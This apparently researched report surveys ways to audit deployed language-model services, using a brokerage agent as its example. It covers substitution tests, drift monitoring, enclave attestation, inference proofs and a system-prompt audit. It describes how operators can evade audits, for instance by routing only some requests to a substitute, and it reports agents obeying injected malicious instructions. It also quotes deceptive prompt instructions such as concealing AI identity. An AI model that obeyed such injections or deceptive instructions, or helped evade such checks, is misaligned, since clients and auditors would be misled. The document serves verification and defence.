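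These results are more than two years old and aren't reliable evidence of what the same companies serve today. They show that undisclosed differences were common at the time of testing, but not that clients got worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the size of the discrepancy was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy ($R^2 \approx 0.39$), and sometimes two versions gave very different answers that were equally wrong.

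### Subtle substitutions and evasive hosts

As far as anyone knows, the hosts in the results above weren't trying to fool an auditor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several detection methods on the assumption that a host might substitute a cheaper model and try to hide it.

One method is to train a classifier, a program that predicts which source a text came from, on answers from the original model and a compressed version. Its accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. Asking the model what it is also worked badly, because the answers did not reveal differences in size, version or compression. A model cannot inspect the file it runs from, so its answer depends on its training and its system prompt. The brokerage could be telling the truth about whose model it uses and still instruct that model to introduce itself under a house name.

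Statistical tests on the text of the answers, such as model equality testing, need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. A host can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute model, because the squared discrepancy shrinks with the square of the share of requests sent there. If the service in the yes-or-no example used the altered model for one request in five, the squared discrepancy would fall from 0.02 to 0.0008, and the auditor would need many more answers to detect it.

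Some services also return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely next tokens. These contain far more information than the text alone. The first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, from April 2025, described them as fairly promising where a service supplies them, but the September revision concludes that software-only methods are fundamentally unreliable. On a busy service, log probabilities vary from one call to the next even when the model hasn't changed, because different hardware and the other requests a server is processing at the same time can shift them slightly.

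This verdict is right for an auditor who needs proof that a service is running one exact file, but too sweeping for one who wants to know whether the model has been replaced with a different one, which Gao and colleagues could usually detect from a few hundred answers.

### Ranking each answer against the reference model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gets more information from each query and works with ordinary questions from real users. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the live service and 100 from the reference model.

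The auditor then scores each answer by how unusual its tokens are for the reference model. At each point in an answer, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The auditor takes the logarithm of the rank of the token that the answer contains (1 for the most probable, 2 for the next, and so on). The score is the average of these logarithms over the whole answer, so improbable tokens raise it.

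Next, the auditor ranks the service's answer against the 100 reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If it scores higher than 83 of them, for example, its rank is 0.83, with ties split at random. If the service runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, so the 100 ranks, one for each prompt, should spread evenly between 0 and 1. They tend to bunch up if the service runs something else.

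The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the ranks are. The auditor sorts the 100 ranks from lowest to highest and compares them with 100 perfectly even positions: 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995. If $d_i$ is the gap between the $i$-th rank and the $i$-th position, the test computes

$$W = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_{100}^2 + \tfrac{1}{1200}.$$

The last term depends only on the number of prompts, so $W$ grows as the ranks move away from the evenly spaced positions. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if evenly distributed ranks would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time.

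Zhu and colleagues compared this with the MMD test of Gao and colleagues, giving each test 100 calls to the service. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. This average runs from about 0.05 for a test that detects nothing to nearly 1 for one that catches even rare substitutions.

| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
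|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, three hidden prompts | 0.892 to 0.895 | 0.766 to 0.802 |
| Gemma 2 9B, three hidden prompts | 0.858 to 0.893 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

The rank-based test is better at detecting 4-bit compression, though only slightly for Llama. Neither test detects 8-bit compression well. Both easily detected the hidden prompts in the last two rows, which were *jailbreaks*, instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. But jailbreaks change a model's answers drastically, while one sentence about preferring the brokerage's funds might change very little outside conversations about funds.

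On live services, the two tests mostly gave similar results. In at least 94% of trials, both detected a difference between the reference and the Llama model served by Nebius and Novita. Their results differed for a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, which the MMD test rejected in every trial and the rank-based test rejected in 19%. This happened because a space was missing at the start of each answer, which shifted every character out of position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

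They also ran the reference model on a different type of graphics chip, where any rejection is in effect a false alarm. The rank-based test rejected it in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, depending on the model, above the nominal rate of 5%. An auditor who needs a strict limit on false accusations should therefore first measure the false alarm rate on known good copies.

### Closed models and their own past

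The rank-based test works only if the auditor can run the reference model, because the token positions come from its internal scores. If the model is open-weight, the auditor only has to download it and pay for the hardware. The brokerage's model is closed, so the auditor would need the developer's help.

The MMD test needs only samples of answers, so if a company resells access to a closed model, an auditor can compare its answers with those from the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers in a similar way, by comparing their endpoints with "fingerprints" of the claimed models. Its benchmark covers 16 models from ten families, including Claude and GPT. But if the developer itself has changed the model, the reseller's answers can match the developer's even though both come from a different version than the one audited.

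An outsider checking the developer's own service can compare its current outputs only with its past ones. This can reveal a change but can't show that the service ran the right model to begin with. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes such drift from substitution. In drift, an endpoint keeps its name and the company regards the model as the same, but the endpoint's configuration has changed since somebody evaluated it.

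In 2025, Grok on X ran with altered system prompts in three incidents, which its developer blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to monitor for such changes. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these fluctuate, it averages each token's value over repeated calls and uses a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods. In trials on 290 altered versions of five small models, it scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the MMD test scored 0.670. At the prices of OpenAI's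 GPT-4.1, an hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

The team watched 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average more than one false alarm a day at each endpoint, so they set a much stricter threshold and reported only jumps that were large compared with an endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 at endpoints serving open-weight models. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the companies knows what happened. In one case, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which probably meant a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text.

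This success is consistent with Cai and colleagues' negative verdict on log probabilities because the two tasks are different. Random variation makes it hard to match a service exactly to a reference model running on other hardware. It does less harm when the auditor compares a service with its own recent past, because the baseline includes the normal variation too. A bigger obstacle is that many services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them.

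In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for log probabilities by looking for prompts on which a model's top two candidates for the first token are almost tied. Suppose two candidates have exactly equal scores, so that each comes up half the time, and a small update raises one score by 0.05. By the temperature formula given earlier, the favoured token's probability rises to about 51% at a temperature of 1, but to more than 99% at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, the auditor would see an even mix of answers turn into the same answer nearly every time. If one candidate had already been far ahead, the auditor would not detect the update at either temperature.

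To find these prompts, the auditor sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On most commercial services, finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then periodically resends these prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints. They report that it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests and detects changes about as well as methods that use log probabilities.

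### Testing the brokerage's agent

If the auditor compared the brokerage's live agent with the bare model, any of these tests would almost certainly find a difference, because the agent has a system prompt and the bare model doesn't. For a fair comparison, the reference model needs the same system prompt, temperature and tool results as the agent. The auditor would therefore have to fix the share prices for the test, or the agent and the reference could receive different prices.

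An auditor with a copy of the system prompt and an account with the developer could build such a reference and put the same questions to it and to the brokerage's agent. A match would support the brokerage's claim about the model and the prompt together, to the extent that the test could detect a change. It would be only weak evidence against a change that affects just the answers to questions the auditor didn't ask. It also would not show whether the agent treats clients well, which needs separate tests of conduct.

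If the answers don't match, the auditor knows that something differs but not what. The brokerage may have switched to a cheaper model or edited its prompt, but a different temperature setting or a stray space can also cause a mismatch. The auditor should therefore ask for deployment records covering the dates in question before accusing anyone of a substitution. The auditor should also save a large set of the agent's answers on the day of the audit, because otherwise there will be no baseline for checking a closed model later.

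An operator who recognises the test queries can defeat any of these methods, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their method against an opponent who knows exactly how it works. The revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* therefore recommends secure hardware that can prove which model is running.

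## Proving that the audited files are the ones in use

Statistical tests can show that the brokerage's agent answers much as the audited model does, but they can't identify the exact file behind an answer. Cryptography can, in principle. It starts with a *hash*, a short code that a standard procedure computes from a file. Anyone who runs the procedure on the same file gets the same code, but changing one weight or one comma in a system prompt gives a completely different one. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists a weight hash among the typical identifiers of a model and a system prompt hash among those of an agent.

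Suppose the brokerage publishes both hashes on its website. An auditor with copies of the files can recompute the hashes and confirm that they match. This proves that the auditor has the files the brokerage named, but not that the server used them to answer a client this morning. The brokerage could publish the approved prompt's hash every day and run the agent on a different prompt. Otsuka and colleagues similarly criticize model cards, in which developers describe a model's training and test results, for giving no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

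To connect the hash to the answer, the server's hardware has to measure the software and files the server has loaded. It must sign the measurement with a key that the operator can't access, or the operator could fake the measurement. The signed statement also has to include the answer. Otherwise the brokerage could show the auditor a genuine signed statement from one server and answer its clients from another.

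Operators often insert the date or the client's name into the system prompt, which changes the hash in every conversation. The brokerage would therefore have to hash the fixed template and let the measured software fill in the rest. Outsiders can use the hash of a short prompt to test guesses at its wording, so an operator that wants to keep the prompt secret would need to add random characters before hashing it.

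### Signed measurements from an enclave

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company running the server can't normally see or alter what happens inside. When the enclave starts, a secure chip records hashes of its firmware and of the software image it has loaded. The chip then signs these hashes with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*. The recipient checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of software it already trusts.

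Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete audit around this hardware. They assume that the developer won't show the auditor its weights and the auditor won't show the developer its test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. Their design has six goals:

- The attestation identifies the model's weights and code.
- It ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
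- The weights and the test questions stay confidential.
- Anyone can look up the hashes and rebuild the enclave's software.
- Nothing from one user's session remains for the next.
- A user can verify that an answer came from the audited model.

The first stage, preparation, is optional. Enclaves have limited memory, so the developer may need a compressed copy of its model. An enclave starts, generates an encryption key pair and attests to its software and public key. The developer checks the attestation and sends the encrypted model. The enclave compresses the model, hashes the original and compressed versions, and returns the compressed one, encrypted. It also publishes, in a public log, an attestation that the model with the second hash is a compressed version of the model with the first.

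For the audit, the developer sends the encrypted model to a fresh enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, which stops malicious code in either party's files from tampering with the measurements. It outputs only one overall result, then publishes an attestation that binds this result to the hashes of the model, test code and questions.

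The last stage takes place when somebody uses the model. Another enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the model, and it shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the attestations. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted question. The reply comes with a new attestation, which is in essence a signature over four items:

$$\text{Sign}\big(H(M),\; p,\; x,\; R\big).$$

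Here $H(M)$ is the hash of the model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $x$ is the answer and $R$ is the audit result. A user who got harmful advice could take this attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audited model produced the advice.

### What the prototype cost, and what it left out

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering news summaries, multiple-choice questions and responses to provocative messages. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Every 100,000 tokens cost \$5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the \$0.12 they cost on the graphics chip.

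The paper's headline figure is lower, at 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics chip, but it appears to compare the graphics chip with an ordinary processor running *without* an enclave (\$2.61). The enclave roughly doubles the cost, and the rest of the overhead comes from not using a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that newer graphics chips that support enclaves could bring the overhead down to about five times, but they did not test this.

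Compression is a bigger problem for an auditor than cost. In the multiple-choice test, the compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of the answers right, while the full model on the graphics chip got 58.9%. The design still lets a developer audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, on the grounds that one approximates the other. The attestation proves that the two files are related, but not that they behave alike. An auditor should therefore insist that the deployed file have the same hash as the audited one.

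The tests also used short system prompts, such as one telling the model that it is a professional summariser, so their results wouldn't apply to the brokerage's agent. The goal of leaving nothing behind between sessions also conflicts with the agent's need to remember its clients. Its stored notes would have to come into the enclave from outside, and the attestation would have to cover them as part of the input.

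Everyone involved must also trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have broken various kinds of enclaves, for instance by making two memory addresses point to the same place. Because an attestation includes the software version, users can refuse versions with known flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves would then be enough to leak the weights.

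Some commercial services already use attestation. Schnabl and colleagues compare their public build process to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes hardware attestation in Google's Private AI Compute (November 2025). Both services exist mainly to keep users' data private, and they don't give a brokerage a ready-made way to prove which system prompt its agent is using.

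### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* of inference relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to its weights, a code that, like a hash, matches only one set of weights. For each answer, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

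Checking a proof can take far less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a random test can catch a wrong product cheaply. Suppose the provider claims that $AB = C$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Redoing the multiplication by the usual method takes about $n^3$ steps. The checker can instead pick a random list of $n$ numbers, $r$, and test whether

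$$A(Br) = Cr,$$

which takes only about $3n^2$ steps. If the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime $p$, and even one entry of $C$ is wrong, the test passes with a probability of at most $1/p$. With a prime of about two billion, like the one Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses for the basic arithmetic, a wrong product would almost never get through. Real proof systems use more elaborate random tests, which cover the whole model and don't require the checker to hold the matrices.

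Until recently these proofs were too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called them infeasible. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that a system called DeepProve took about 526 seconds on 32 processor threads to prove an inference over 16 tokens by GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

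In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics chip. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

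The table compares FlashProve with three other systems. The figures for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for FlashProve-Next come from Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026). Each test used different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model and parameters | Job | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
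|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 152 tokens | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes FlashProve's task easier than if the model used all of them. Even so, generating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model on a standard server.

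### What the proofs cover

Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one generated token by default. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as a shorter reply. A Sable proof covers every token in the reply, the random sampling, and where the reply ends.

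Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, and its rounding makes log probabilities shift slightly from one call to the next. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest company therefore can't add exact proofs to its current service and has to serve the whole-number model instead, which may be slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

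Another limitation of Sable for commercial models is that each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. Solberg therefore recommends it for auditors of open-weight models, whose weights are already public. A request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so an auditor could afford to check a sample of answers.

FlashProve-Next, a preprint by an independent researcher, checks random samples of ordinary floating-point computation instead. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule together, so a client can confirm that the committed prompt is in use without reading it. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$, the same formula as for a run of clean tests.

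By default $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the checker takes 105 samples from each of three groups of steps. The chance of missing the fault in one group is then $2^{-105}$. This chance has to be so small because a cheating provider could generate proof after proof and publish only one that passes. Even with $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success would be about $2^{-41}$.

Song acknowledges that, under the same default, a provider can skip almost half of the computation in a group, or replace almost half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. The brokerage would need to replace only the few tokens that name a fund. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 would require 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and it still wouldn't reliably catch a change that small. Song's full test took about 1,000 times as long as the inference it proved. A faster version took 450 seconds, but it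 gives a weaker guarantee, and Song has not finished the mathematical argument that this version keeps the weights secret.

As far as public reports show, no large commercial service offers these proofs yet. FlashProve is an unmaintained research prototype limited to 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it for Claude. The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with \$20 million in funding. According to noze, it offers a 16,000-token window and labels its results as alpha, meaning an early test version. The company reports 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code, as Infobae notes.

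An auditor who already holds the weights can use the much less demanding method described in *TOPLOC*. The server saves a fingerprint of the model's internal activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor then runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results. In the published tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The auditor needs the full system prompt as well as the weights, so the method suits an appointed auditor better than a client.

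### Checking the prompt before each run

Most of this work concerns the model, but an operator can change an agent's behaviour far more easily by editing its system prompt. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that also checks the prompt, designed for organisations whose agents send requests to one another. Just before a request reaches the model, the software compares the running model, a web-search tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values, and refuses the request if any of them differs.

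Nguyen and Husain tested the system on simulated agents that ran university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They used five models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions, for a planned 75 trials per attack. In one attack, they added a hidden instruction to the agent's system prompt. The models refused to follow it in 27% of trials without the check, while the software stopped it every time when the check was on. In another attack, they replaced the model itself. The check caught every substitution, but without it nothing stopped the attack, because the substitute did the job.

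The perfect scores are unsurprising, since comparing two hashes either finds a difference or doesn't, but they depend on the software receiving the true values. The simulation ran all the organisations in a single process on one computer, without hardware measurements. The values came from the same machine that ran the agent, so anyone who controlled it could report the approved hash while using another prompt. Nguyen and Husain say that a signature would have added nothing to their simulation, because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. In the brokerage's case, the brokerage is that untrusted party.

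The simulation also checked each request only when it first entered the network, and didn't check the other agents that the request reached later. Two of the five models were GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so the test of the model presumably compared names and not weights. A brokerage that rents a closed model wouldn't have access to the weights either. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since all the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request, not counting the time to hash the prompt.

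### The brokerage's chain of evidence

To prove its first claim, the brokerage would have to combine these methods. Because the developer keeps the weights, both companies would need enclaves and the developer would have to cooperate. The evidence would have four links.

| Link | What it rules out | Whom the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor hashes the prompt it has read, and an enclave hashes the weights it has tested | Swapping the audited files for others and claiming that the audit covered them | Whoever keeps the list of approved hashes |
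| The developer's server attests to the weights it has loaded | A cheaper or retrained model | The chip maker, and the builder of the developer's software image |
| The brokerage's server attests to its scaffold and prompt | An edited prompt | The chip maker, and the builder of the brokerage's software image |
| The developer's enclave signs the model's hash, the full input and the answer | A genuine attestation from one server alongside answers from another | The chip maker, and whoever supplies the software that checks the signatures |

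The software image is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the brokerage's image loads the approved prompt, has the chip measure it, and then adds a sentence about the firm's own funds before calling the model. The prompt's hash would be correct, and so would the image's if the auditor had approved the image without reading its code. The auditor therefore has to inspect the source code and rebuild the image from it to confirm that it produces the approved hash. The signature over the full input also allows the auditor to compare what reached the model with the approved prompt and catch the extra sentence.

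The check depends just as much on the list of approved hashes. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation approves its own agents' prompts. A brokerage employee with access to both the prompt and the list could change the prompt and replace its approved hash, and every later check would pass. The auditor should keep its own signed copy of the list or publish it in a log that the brokerage can't edit.

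Few clients will check a signature themselves. The brokerage's app would probably do it for them, so they would be relying on the brokerage again. It would be better for the auditor to open ordinary client accounts, collect signed answers and verify them with its own software.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor would no longer have to trust a chip maker for the developer's part of the chain. But checking a FlashProve proof requires the model's full input as well as its answer, and that input includes the brokerage's hidden prompt. An auditor who had read the prompt could check the proof, but a client couldn't. The prompt, the client's holdings and the results of a fund search could also easily exceed 1,024 tokens in total.

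Even a complete chain proves only that the approved files ran. If the auditor had approved a prompt that told the agent to favour the brokerage's funds, every signature would still be valid, and the evidence would show that the agent serving clients used that prompt. Otsuka and colleagues point out that verifying what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. In nearly half of the trials in Nguyen and Husain's simulation, agents with the approved model, tools and prompt still followed malicious instructions hidden in the notes they read. The compressed model that Schnabl and colleagues audited in the enclave gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the provocative messages. The attestation shows that this figure is genuine, but the auditor still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

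## Reading the system prompt

With a valid signature, an auditor knows which system prompt an agent is using, but someone still has to read the prompt. Its wording can have legal consequences. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison for writing system prompts to get around the ethical limits of an AI companion app.

The auditor first collects every layer of instructions the model receives, then splits the text into single instructions and labels each one. Finally, the auditor looks for instructions that are missing or that contradict each other.

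### Collecting every layer

The file an operator calls its system prompt is often only part of what the model reads. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. The model could still describe detailed rules for using the tool, and when he asked where they came from, it answered that the core prompt is followed by blocks of text for whichever features are switched on in that session. An auditor with the scaffold's code can check this answer, which isn't proof on its own.

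Every tool also comes with a description of when and how the model should use it, and these descriptions can contain other instructions. In 2025 Willison logged the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a tool description with the instruction that a second agent's outputs "should generally be trusted". Tool text can also be longer than the prompt. Lin and colleagues' copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while a copy with the full tool definitions has 237,000.

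Some agents receive instructions in the middle of a session. For example, if a user of OpenAI's Codex CLI sets a goal for the agent, the software adds further prompts at the end of a turn. An auditor who reads only the opening text will miss these prompts.

The developer may add instructions that even the operator can't see. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, and it answered correctly, though he hadn't supplied the date. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Another user extracted a longer text that included a default setting for how wordy the answers should be. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but could not confirm it. The brokerage rents its model in much the same way, so it may not know every instruction its agent receives.

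The auditor should therefore record the complete requests that the scaffold sends to the model in several kinds of session, instead of accepting a single file from the brokerage. These recordings include the operator's prompt, the later insertions and the tool descriptions. They don't include anything the developer adds on its own servers, so the auditor has to ask the developer for that.

### Labelling each instruction

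AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance) is a method for the next two steps. It divides a prompt into *spans*, each usually one sentence containing one instruction. It then excludes from the audit "core logic", the instructions that the product can't work without, such as one to store users' preferences with a memory tool. If the same sentence also forbids storing private information, the audit still covers that clause.

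Each remaining span gets a label of +1 (protective of users) or −1 (problematic) on every relevant dimension. The table's last column paraphrases instructions that Lin and colleagues found in real products.

| Dimension | What the auditor checks | A problematic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Whether the agent must disclose that it is an AI | Never say that you are an AI |
| Truthfulness | Whether it must be honest and admit uncertainty | Ignore a trigger that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
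| Privacy | Whether it must limit and explain its use of personal data | Work the user's information into answers without revealing that you have it |
| Action safety | Whether it must check actions before and after taking them | If a command's expected output doesn't appear, assume that it worked |
| User agency | Whether it must leave decisions to the user | Steer the conversation somewhere new without being asked |
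| Unsafe requests | Whether it must refuse harmful requests | Place no limits on violent sexual fiction |
| Harm prevention | Whether it must avoid dangerous advice and refer people to help | Refuse to discuss emotional topics, and offer no support |
| Fairness and neutrality | Whether it must avoid discrimination and partisan slant | Consider yourself free to say anything, however offensive |

The labelling takes three rounds. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the prompt once for each dimension and proposes labels, under instructions to include anything that might be relevant. Trained annotators then reject proposals the text doesn't support and add spans the model missed. Finally, three experts settle the labels together, and a problematic label stands only if all three agree.

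Lin and colleagues chose this strict rule because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation. The rule also means the audit will miss some bad instructions. If each expert independently flagged a bad instruction 80% of the time, all three would flag it only $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the time. The experts discussed their cases, so the audit probably missed fewer than this example suggests, but it still likely undercounts problematic instructions.

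Excluding core logic is riskier in an audit of the brokerage. If the brokerage described its product as a sales assistant for its own funds, an instruction to sell those funds would arguably be core logic and get no label. An auditor looking for a conflict of interest therefore has to read the core instructions too.

### The audit of 88 products

Lin and colleagues applied the method to 88 commercial products, including 37 general-purpose chatbots, 25 coding assistants and 9 autonomous agents. All but one (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction. Only 21 (23.9%) had protective instructions on all eight dimensions, and 14 of those were general-purpose chatbots. The reviewers found at least one problematic instruction in 34 products (38.6%).

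The paper's abstract reports 3,249 reviewed instructions, but the final dataset has 2,420 entries from 1,818 spans, and the paper does not explain the difference. Each entry is one label on one dimension. Of these entries, 2,346 are protective and 74 are problematic. The experts set aside another 44 entries, from 29 spans, as a grey area, including instructions to mimic a human being, to keep a conversation going for as long as the user wants, and to let users override the default behaviour.

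Problematic instructions were most common under user agency, where they appeared in 18.2% of products. Many were in coding assistants and autonomous agents, whose prompts told the model to carry out planned actions without asking the user. Such an instruction may be convenient in a programming tool, but in a brokerage it could lead an agent to place an order the client never approved.

Before the second round, six annotators labelled the same 20 spans and reached a pairwise agreement of 0.933. Only about 3% of the final entries are problematic, so if the 20 spans were typical, they probably contained one problematic instruction or none. The annotators could agree almost perfectly on them without having to recognise a problematic instruction. They then worked on separate sets of prompts, so the paper has no measure of their agreement on the full dataset.

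The comparison between companies needs similar care. Anthropic came first, with an average of 62.3 protective entries and 0.1 problematic ones per product, but an Anthropic model had proposed the labels. People reviewed its proposals and could add to them, though they may have been less likely to notice something the model had left out. Willison uses an OpenAI model to summarise changes to Claude's prompts because he doesn't trust Claude to do it. An auditor could likewise repeat the first round of labelling with a model from another company.

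Counting labels also favours long prompts. Between 2024 and 2025 the average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt grew even faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000. The paper also calculates a balance for each product,

$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of protective and problematic labels. This gives every instruction the same weight, so a prompt with 19 minor safeguards and one order to conceal fees would score 90%. For a single product, the text of the problematic instructions is far more useful than the score.

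### Where the 88 prompts came from

Most operators would not hand their prompts to researchers, so Lin and colleagues took them from six public collections on GitHub. Some of the prompts had leaked and others had been disclosed. People often extract prompts by persuading a model to repeat its instructions, but the model can invent a plausible text instead. The collections' maintainers said they repeat each extraction in separate chats and check that the results match. This catches text the model invents at random, but not a passage it leaves out every time.

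Lin and colleagues also compared copies of the same product's prompt in different collections, using

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{matched characters}}{\text{length of copy 1} + \text{length of copy 2}}.$$

Of the 88 prompts, 50 appeared in more than one collection. The copies overlapped by more than 70% for 22 of these, including eight with an overlap of at least 99%. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection, so accepting them as authentic means trusting its maintainers.

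Copies of a real prompt can have a low overlap. If the shorter copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt were contained word for word in the longer one, the overlap would be only $2 \times 102 / (102 + 237)$, or 60%. Copies also differ because companies revise their prompts. Still, the paper's claim that the comparison "confirmed high overlap" is too strong, because only a quarter of the 88 prompts passed the 70% mark.

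The collections probably overrepresent products whose prompts are easy to extract, and any prompt may have changed since someone copied it. The audit is good evidence that commercial prompts contain instructions like those in the table, but its percentages are rough estimates for popular products and can't show what any one company is running today.

### Missing and conflicting instructions

AISPA is better at judging the text of a prompt than at detecting omissions. The first-round model has to consider "notable omissions", but it must attach each label to an exact quotation, and a missing instruction has no text to quote. The auditor can find omissions by listing the dimensions that have no protective label. Across the 88 products, the largest gaps were in privacy and unsafe requests, which only about 60% of the prompts covered.

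Training may have taught a model to refuse harmful requests even if its system prompt doesn't mention them. Still, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its app's prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle such requests better than it did without a prompt. Missing instructions are therefore a reason to test the model, but they don't by themselves show that it behaves harmfully.

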